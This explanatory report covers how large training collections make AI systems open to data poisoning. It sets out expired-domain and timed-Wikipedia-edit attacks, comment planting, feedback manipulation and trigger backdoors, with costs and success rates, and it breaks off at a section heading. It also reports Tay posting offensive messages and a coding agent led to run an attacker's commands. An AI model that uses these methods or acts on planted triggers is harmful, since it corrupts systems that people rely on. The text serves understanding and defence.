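# How dependence on large data volumes opens AI systems and connected devices to poisoning, manipulation and surveillance

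## Why these systems need so much data, and what poisoning means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and networks of connected devices both depend on data that their operators gather in bulk. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from trillions of words, most of them copied from public web pages. A traffic service estimates the speed on a road from drivers' phones. Nobody inspects all of this data, and strangers produce much of it, so an outsider can corrupt what a system learns or steer what it does. Anyone with access to the data can also use it to watch the people it describes.

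### Learning from examples

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To separate photographs of dogs from those of fish, a developer collects correctly labelled examples of both and runs a training program on them. The program adjusts a model, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. In each round of training, the model produces an answer for an example, and the program measures how far that answer is from the label, without checking whether the label is true. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced this error, called the loss. After many rounds, the model can usually classify photographs it was not trained on.

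In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use as much text as they can find. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, and then on judgements about which of two replies is better. These later data sets are far smaller, and developers usually choose them more carefully, but attackers can still poison them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks on fine-tuning as well as attacks on earlier training.

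### Why the collections grew

Researchers once trained AI models on a few thousand examples that someone had picked and checked. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the move from there to billions of samples crawled from the internet, too many for anyone to check each one by hand. The research group Epoch AI estimates that data sets for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year and that the largest models use tens of trillions of words. Reading ten trillion words at 250 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 76,000 years.

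Part of the growth follows from a result about how to spend computing power. Training cost is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. One of their three methods fitted the loss with the formula

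L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model (text is never wholly predictable), the middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last term is the penalty for having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. All three methods gave about the same answer, which is that N and D should grow in equal proportion. A hundred times the computing power should buy a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text.

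To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computing budget on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is the usual rule of thumb. By their estimates, a model with one billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and a model with one trillion on 21.2 trillion.

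The figure of 20 is approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a calibration against real training runs, since it does not follow exactly from the fitted constants, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that the best ratio falls when the text is better. In practice, developers have departed from the rule mostly by using more text. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a small model for longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives an example in which replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one, trained on 2.84 times the prescribed data, cuts the total computation for training and use by 28%. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used more than ten times the amount the rule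 prescribes.

The rule sets how much text a model needs, but it doesn't require the text to come from strangers. The open web is where that much text is available.

### Fleets of devices

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial devices, such as electricity meters, phones, cars and factory sensors, that sense, report and often act over a network. Operators want many of them because averaging many readings reduces error. If each of a hundred thermometers is off by about one degree, and their errors are independent, the average is off by only about a tenth of a degree. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of sensors. Cheap, inaccurate devices are therefore worth having in large numbers if their errors are independent, but readings forged by one person do not meet that condition.

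Operators use some readings directly to estimate current conditions, such as the load on a power line or the speed of traffic, and use others as training data. A carmaker can collect footage from the vehicles it has sold and train a driving model on it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes federated learning as a method in which devices train a model together without pooling their raw data; each device sends a model update to a server, which combines the updates. The operator then sees even less of what any one device contributed.

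### What counts as data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing or altering data that a system will learn from in order to change what it learns. This intent separates poisoning from random error, such as a web page turned into gibberish by a decoding fault. It also separates poisoning from bias, which can arise without an attacker. A collection may lean heavily towards one country or one opinion because of who writes on the web, and the model will pick up that lean.

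Poisoning is also defined by its timing, since it affects what a system learns in training. Input manipulation instead steers a finished system through the data it reads while in use, without changing what it learned. For systems that classify or predict, NIST calls this evasion and places it at the deployment stage, with poisoning at the training stage. Sending forged measurements to a power grid's estimator (false data injection) is also not poisoning, unless those measurements later go into a training set. However, Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "poisoning" for changes to the training procedure itself, which they and NIST call model poisoning.

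Spam filters provided early examples of both poisoning and input manipulation in 2004. By then, most popular filters learned from the user's own mail. They counted how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate messages, and scored new mail by those counts. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts two attacks on a filter named POPFile that he had presented at a conference at MIT. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the messages got through. When he sent 10,000 messages to a single user and learned from feedback which ones had arrived, he found a small set of words that would get a spam past the filter. Wittel and Wu reported in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that after they added 100 common English words to a spam, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 copies as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114,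 classified none as legitimate. People called such tricks "Bayes poison", but under the definition used here they were input manipulation, because they changed the message and not the filter.

In a technical report of March 2004, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added ordinary English words to the spam in a collection of 2,893 messages, about a sixth of which were spam, and trained a filter on the result. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It still caught all the spam, but it also marked more legitimate mail as spam. Its precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%, and from 94% to 84% in a version that used only the most informative words. The report fits the definition of poisoning and predates the attacks that NIST lists as the first, which were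 in 2006 against software that writes detection rules for computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters.

Stern and colleagues did not think the danger was immediate, because the big spammers would all have to cooperate and any one of them could do better by defecting. The researchers also expected poisoning to have little effect on a filter already trained on plenty of clean mail, since the effect would be inversely proportional to the amount of clean data. Graham-Cumming's own attempt at real poisoning, in 2006, looked just as unpromising. He needed 341,700 junk messages to get 101 spams delivered.

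### Random errors and chosen examples

Judging by those numbers, an attacker with no particular target may need to poison a large amount of data. Volume matters less when the attacker wants to alter one specific thing.

A simplified spam filter, trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, might score each word by the share of messages containing it that are spam. "Mortgage" appears in 200 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so it scores 95%. The name of a small roofing firm appears in four legitimate messages and no spam, so it scores zero. If a careless clerk flips 400 labels at random, a fifth of the total, "mortgage" drops to 77% on average and the roofing firm rises to 20%. Both scores are less accurate, but "mortgage" is still above 50% and the roofing firm still below it.

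Suppose instead that a rival sends 12 spam messages that mention the firm, and the user correctly marks them as spam. Of the 16 messages that contain the firm's name, 12 are now spam, so the name scores 75%, which will count heavily against the firm's next quotation. The score for "mortgage" has not changed. The poison count (the number of poisoned examples) is 12 and the poison rate (their share of the training set) is 0.6%, compared with an error rate of 20% in the clerk's case. The rival had to outweigh only the four honest messages that mentioned the firm, and the other 1,996 hardly mattered.

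Neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, show the same contrast. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy stayed above 90%. With ten possible digits, about ten of the 100 random labels are correct by chance, so about eleven of every 101 labels name the correct digit and about ten name each wrong one. This small margin favours the correct digit across the whole training set, while the errors roughly cancel out. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that the errors came from an unreliable process, not an adversary. Pretraining also tolerates noise. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, made random gibberish 20% of the data for small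 language models, and the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%.

In a contrasting experiment, reported in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained the last layer of an existing image-recognition network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs plus a single poisoned one. The poisoned photograph could, for example, look to a person like an ordinary dog and be labelled "dog", while the network's numerical representation of it was very close to that of one particular fish. When training drew the boundary to put the poisoned photograph among the dogs, the network classified that fish as a dog too. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets tested, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

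This set-up made the attack easier, because the attacker knew the network's parameters and the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit any single example exactly. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned images instead of one, and the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time. Those 50 images were still less than a thousandth of that training set.

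### Three things a poisoner may want

Some poisoning aims to degrade a whole system, and NIST classifies it as an attack on availability. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this to the SpamBayes filter in 2008 with spam messages that contained an entire dictionary, which taught the filter to associate nearly every word with spam. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most users. A poison rate means little without its unit, though. These messages were only 1% of the training set by number, but they were very long. At 2% by number, they held more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, which is a rate above 85% by word count.

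Targeted poisoning changes one or a few answers and leaves the rest alone. The planted dog photograph and the roofing firm are both examples. Nelson and colleagues tried a version of the roofing firm attack against SpamBayes. When 100 attack messages were added to a mailbox of 5,000 and the attacker could guess half the words in the message to be blocked, the filter misfiled that message 32% of the time. Such damage is hard to notice because overall accuracy barely changes.

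A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Fendley and colleagues trace the idea in neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which the poisoned training images were stop signs with stickers added digitally. The resulting model read ordinary stop signs correctly and misread those with the sticker. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases with the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears, and the model's performance on clean inputs, which should look normal. An attacker using a sticker must control both the training data and the later input, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require both. A backdoor in a language model may not require control of the input, because the trigger can be a name or topic that users will type of their own accord.

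### The argument from volume

The case that large collections make these systems easier to attack rests on five premises:

1. The collections are too large to check.
2. Outsiders can write to them.
3. The amount of poison an attacker needs does not grow in step with the collection.
4. The effect of the poison lasts into the deployed system.
5. Checking costs more as the collection grows.

Conclusion: dependence on volume favours the attacker.

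The argument depends most on the third premise. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, say 1%, a collection of a thousand examples would take ten poisoned ones and a collection of a billion would take ten million, so growth would be a defence. It offers no such protection if a fixed number is enough. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried, whereas Stern and colleagues expected clean data to dilute the poison.

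The other premises can fail independently. Outsiders who can write to the web may still have trouble getting a particular text into a particular training set, although Carlini and colleagues found ways to do so through expired web domains and the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Post-training may remove what a model learned in pretraining. The fifth premise concerns a trend, whereas the first describes a present limit. If the efficiency of automatic checks improves faster than collections grow, a defender could gain the advantage even if the first four premises are true.

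The same argument applies to connected devices, with some changes. An attacker writes to the collection by controlling a device or forging its messages. When the readings feed an estimate of current conditions, there is no trained model in which the effect could persist. The argument fits surveillance least well, because someone who wants to watch people through these collections has to read the data but never needs to add any. If a large volume of data helps them, it does so in a different way.

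## How outsiders get data into a large collection

Anyone can put up a web page, but a poisoned page has no effect until a developer trains on it. Most research on poisoning does not examine how the page gets into the training set. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2023 study (revised in 2024) is the founding work on this question, point to hundreds of papers that assume an attacker can already change the set. The argument from volume rests on two premises that depend on what happens before training, namely that nobody can check these collections and that outsiders can write to them. The relevant figure is the inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of text planted on the web ends up in a finished training set.

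### Lists of addresses and snapshots

Developers usually get web collections in one of two forms. The first is a list of web addresses. The maintainers of LAION-5B, for instance, publish the addresses and captions of five billion images, and developers have to download the images themselves. The images would fill several hundred terabytes and many belong to other people, so publishing only the list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems.

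The other form is a snapshot, a full copy of the content at a particular time. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its English edition twice a month. The Common Crawl foundation has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). Much of the text that language models learn from comes from that archive. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine open training collections built directly on it, and adds that the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are also built on it. The paper also notes that filters can only remove pages. A page that Common Crawl never fetches therefore cannot enter any of these collections through it.

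A developer who works from a list of addresses trusts that each one still leads to what the maintainer saw when compiling the list. A developer who uses a snapshot trusts that editors or moderators removed any vandalism before the program copied the content. Carlini and colleagues devised an attack on each assumption.

### Buying expired domains

In split-view poisoning, the page that the maintainer saw differs from the page that the developer later downloads. Registrars lease domain names, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put new content at the old addresses. The published list stays the same, so a developer's software fetches the new owner's picture and files it under the old caption. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the collection, because every download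 after the purchase includes the new picture.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten image collections to see which had expired, and then worked out what an attacker could buy. Six of the collections show the range:

| Collection | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
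| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. Older collections tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a new one can be exposed the day it is released. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some of the domains visited early on had already expired by its release.

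This attack works only if developers still download the collection. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains from each collection and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022, returning an error message instead of a picture. They received about 15 million requests a month. Some came from ordinary web crawlers, so the researchers counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of a collection's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that collection. Even with this strict count, they report more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

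They also tested whether pictures alone could do damage, using their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" with copies of one unrelated picture. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on the whole altered collection. If the attack worked, the model would classify the unrelated picture as an apple. With 1,000 poisoned images per target, a poison rate of 0.00025%, it worked for 60% of targets. In a second version, they tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe, and about 90% of the attempts succeeded. Each version had only ten targets, so these percentages are rough. A developer who removes duplicate images might also have caught the 1,000 identical copies. Still, the attacker in this test had a budget of only $1,000 and no control over the captions.

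The paper's peer reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large data set released in the past decade, including three that came out after their first draft. Both points seem right. The weakness is in how people publish these collections, and maintainers can fix it by publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, as six of them now do.

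### Editing just before a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. An attacker can time the edit, though, because the copying program starts on known dates and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking nearly a day for the English edition. From earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Once copied, a malicious edit stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later.

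A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program copies the article, or so early that an editor reverts it first. The researchers weighed these two risks using 18 months of edit history and estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. They made no edits themselves. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate for the other languages was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

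The 6.5% is the success rate per edit, not the share of Wikipedia that someone could corrupt. The researchers expect limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses to keep the corrupted share far below that. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits within roughly a day, which would be hard to hide. An attacker could more realistically target a handful of chosen articles.

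Wikipedia has also become a smaller part of training data. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. As collections have grown, the share an attacker can reach through Wikipedia has shrunk, but the collections have also taken in millions of sites that fewer editors watch.

### Signs of real use

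Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks by looking for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, around 183 million images had changed in some way by August 2022, too many to examine, so the researchers checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They concluded that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack, but the search also showed how easily one could go unnoticed among ordinary changes.

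Since then, some people have begun to poison the web openly. They put bad pages online and wait for crawlers, without buying domains or timing their edits. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to sabotage AI models by feeding crawlers corrupted text and code. Other activists run "tarpits", which waste crawlers' time by trapping them in endless mazes of generated pages.

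In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl's scans from January to June 2026 for eight public sites that Reddit users had named as sources of this material. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites, including 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. They then searched part of FineWeb, a published training set, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents, which proves that such a page can get into a training set. However, Nepenthes exists mainly to waste crawlers' time, so the page hardly counts as data poisoning. The researchers trained no models on the material, and its effect is unknown.

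Governments and their allies have produced far more text. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl holds around two billion items, and developers filter them before training, so a model may not have learned from the archived articles. For more direct evidence, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word, so its training data very probably included the text. In the same test, it did not reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

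DFRLab takes that failure as a sign that Meta didn't train on the archived pages. But Meta could have trained on them without the model memorising them, since models seldom reproduce text that appears only once or twice in their training data. Most of Pravda's articles appeared after Llama 3.1's training data ended, so this test could not measure their influence.

Some reported poisoning successes are actually input manipulation. A Reddit group that posts falsehoods for AI companies to collect once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). This was most likely input manipulation, because a search summary draws on pages found when the user asks a question.

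Almost all the checking between the archive and the training set is automatic. To test how well it works, Zhang and colleagues had three people examine samples of Poison Fountain's output, who found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code. Yet 93.6% of the project's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for preparing training code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three text pipelines passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose, but they filter on features such as length, language, repetition and format, and none removed prose for being false. The six language models tested did little better, agreeing only weakly to moderately with the human judgements.

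This supports the premise that nobody really checks these collections, at least for the public pipelines. Commercial developers don't publish their pipelines, and their checks may be stricter.

### Comments on other people's pages

The routes so far require an attacker to own a site, buy an expired one or time an edit to Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an easier one, which is to post comments under articles on ordinary websites. They estimated the inclusion probability as a product of three chances:

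P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the program that extracts a page's main text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the filters from Dolma 3. General rules on length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the pages that remained, so 5.5% passed all three.

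The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The filters score whole pages, and only 7.2% of pages with their genuine comments passed, so most of the planted comments were lost along with pages that would have failed anyway. The low figure for the filters is therefore a poor measure of their ability to spot poison. Having a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not raise the survival rate significantly.

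Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the finished set, the number that was enough in the 2025 experiments by Anthropic and its partners. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives about 192,000 pages drawn at random from the crawl. Only 3.4% of those have comments, so the attacker would have to post about 6,500 times, which commenting software can handle. Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without one. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search about 850,000 random pages but post roughly the same number of comments, if such pages are otherwise typical.

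The 0.13% estimate rests on a single open filtering pipeline and uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for the private crawlers of the large AI companies. These choices could make it too high or too low. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, for fear of harming real ones, so they could not measure how many comments a spam filter or a moderator would have stopped. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler returns to a page after the attacker has commented on it. Accounting for either of these omissions would lower the estimate.

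Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on documents that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived the rewriting in 65.3% of cases. Strings of random characters, which an attacker might use to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2%. With rewriting, an attacker would need to plant text on about 16 million random pages, instead of 192,000, to get 250 gibberish documents into the training data. The inclusion probability therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants to plant.

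Advertising fails as a way to get text into Common Crawl, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites whose owners never look at the advertisement. Most online advertisements load only when a browser runs a script on the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its archive and found that nearly all were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When they visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts, most advertisements appeared, but typically inside separate frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text.

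The same obstacle kept articles from an actual influence operation out of Common Crawl. DFRLab checked pages from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China websites, and found that Common Crawl had stored them without the article text, which loaded by script. Press releases on the same sites did not load by script, and Llama 3.1 could reproduce one of them almost verbatim.

### Contractors, shared data sets and user feedback

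Developers pay contractors to write sample replies and compare replies for post-training, and a dishonest contractor can poison the comparisons. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports experiments in which poisoned comparisons corrupted first the reward model, the program that scores replies during training, and then the language model trained with those scores. In many cases, a language model poisoned to praise a chosen name did so on at least 95% of test prompts after three rounds of training. Making it criticise the name was harder. An outsider can use this route only by getting hired as a contractor or corrupting one.

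Shared data sets are easier to reach, because developers often build on data and partly trained models that others have published, and an outsider can publish these too. The attack then depends on a developer choosing to use them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and models used in post-training can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Poisoned data can also pass from a large collection into smaller ones drawn from it. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image collections whole, and that smaller sets such as LAION-Aesthetics consist almost entirely of images from them.

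Anyone with an account can submit user feedback. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, was an early example of the risk. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), the company shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. Developers now collect feedback more cautiously, often as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that they use in a later round of training. This ought to limit the damage, because the user writes the prompt and casts the vote but the model writes the answer.

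Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this limit. Their attacker writes prompts that make the model produce a chosen falsehood some of the time, and upvotes it whenever it appears. To test how much this kind of training could change a model, the researchers first put 200 poisoned examples directly into the data alongside 1,800 ordinary ones. The seven-billion-parameter model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. They report that an attacker with only prompts and votes could also plant false facts, using a few hundred interactions. At a company with millions of users, those few hundred votes would be mixed with far more than 1,800 honest ones. That would protect the model only if an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned data rather than the number of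 poisoned examples.

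## Whether a larger data set dilutes the poison

The third premise of the argument from volume is that the amount of poison an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the data set. If that is true, millions of clean examples may not protect a model from a few hundred poisoned ones.

### Means and medians

The case for dilution is easiest to see with simple averages. Suppose ten thermometers around a town all read 20 degrees, and someone replaces one reading with 120. The mean rises from 20 to 30. With 10,000 thermometers, the same forgery raises it to only 20.01. In general, if a share ε of the readings is false, the mean moves by

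ε × (average false reading − average honest reading)

If the number of false readings stays fixed while the network grows, ε falls and the error falls with it.

However, the formula sets no limit on how large the false reading can be. A single thermometer that reports 100,020 degrees moves the mean of 10,000 readings by ten degrees. An operator can discard impossible values or use the median, the middle reading when all of them are in order. One forged reading, however extreme, moves the median by at most one place in that order. If all the forged readings are higher than the honest ones, the median falls at the 50.5th percentile of the honest readings when 1% of all readings are forged, and at about the 56th when 10% are. The attacker can put the median wherever they like only when at least half the readings are false.

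An attacker must forge a certain share of the readings to shift the median, or a mean that excludes impossible values, by a given amount. The same shift in a network a hundred times larger therefore takes a hundred times as many forgeries.

### Why a rare trigger is different

Accurate thermometers reduce the effect of a forged reading on the average because they all measure the same temperature. The documents in a training set cover many different subjects, and most of them don't affect what a model learns about any particular phrase.

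A very simple language model could be a table that records what came after each phrase in the training text. Suppose an attacker invents a phrase that nobody else uses and puts it once in each of 250 documents, always followed by gibberish. The table will show gibberish after all 250 uses of the phrase, whether the collection holds a million documents or a billion. The poison rate is a thousand times lower in the larger collection, but the table's entry is the same because the phrase never appears in the clean documents. By contrast, the rival who poisoned the spam filter against a roofing firm had to outweigh four honest messages.

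In a neural network, unlike in this table, every example adjusts the same parameters, so training on billions of clean documents might overwrite whatever 250 poisoned ones had changed. A pattern that rare might also be too weak to learn at all. The table gives a reason to doubt dilution, but only experiments can show what happens in real models.

### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, a short string of characters, and to write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, the trigger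 and several hundred random tokens.

The researchers trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla rule prescribes. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random positions and trained each of the 24 combinations three times, which made 72 models.

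To test the backdoor, the researchers had the models continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so a perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

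The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The two ways of counting lead to very different estimates of the attacker's work:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
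| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, the largest model was about as hard to poison as the smallest. It would have been about 22 times as hard if attackers needed to poison 0.1% of the training data.

However, the larger models in this comparison read more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. The count could have stayed constant because these two effects cancelled out. The extra runs at half and double the data help to separate them, because they vary the clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well in those runs too, but a fourfold range is narrow, so part of the result at 13 billion parameters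 may still be due to larger models learning more from each example.

The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. Halfway through, each model had processed half of its poisoned documents, but the amount of clean text processed varied greatly between models. With 500 poisoned documents, the models' results overlapped throughout training.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training from a saved copy of the half-trained model, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training, almost regardless of the rate. They also trained copies saved early, midway and near the end of the original training on the same poisoned examples.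 All three learned the switch within four batches containing only poisoned examples, although the last copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. A model updates its parameters once per batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, each poisoned document has the most effect when an attacker's documents are scattered thinly through a huge collection.

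Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as data sets grow, because a larger data set offers more places to plant documents while the number required stays nearly the same. They tested whether the number required stays nearly the same. Whether a larger data set makes planting easier also depends on the probability that a planted document ends up in the training data, which they did not measure because they inserted the poison directly. A developer who collects more text but filters it more strictly could leave the attacker no better off.

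### Opinions about well-known companies

An invented trigger is the easiest case for the attacker, because it appears only in the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues, who also estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, tested a harder case by training models on text that promoted one well-known company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the promotional text did so a little over half the time.

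They report their results by poison rate, from 0.001% to 0.1% of training tokens. But they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is possible to work out the approximate number of poisoned tokens as well:

| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the promoted company (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
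| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

At the same poisoning rate of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far as the smaller one. With nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, the two shifted by similar amounts, although the larger one was trained on eleven times as much text. The shifts match less closely in other comparisons. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted a 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter one by 11.

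This is harder to explain with the table of phrases, since the web is full of text about Boeing and Airbus. But very little of that text directly answers a question such as which of the two is better for cargo airlines, as the poison did. The amount of honest text about a company may matter less than the amount that answers the same question. The comparison covers only small models and three pairs of companies, and, as with the one in pretraining, larger models may simply learn faster. The figures are also for models straight out of pretraining, so they don't show whether the shift outlasts post-training.

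### Fine-tuning data

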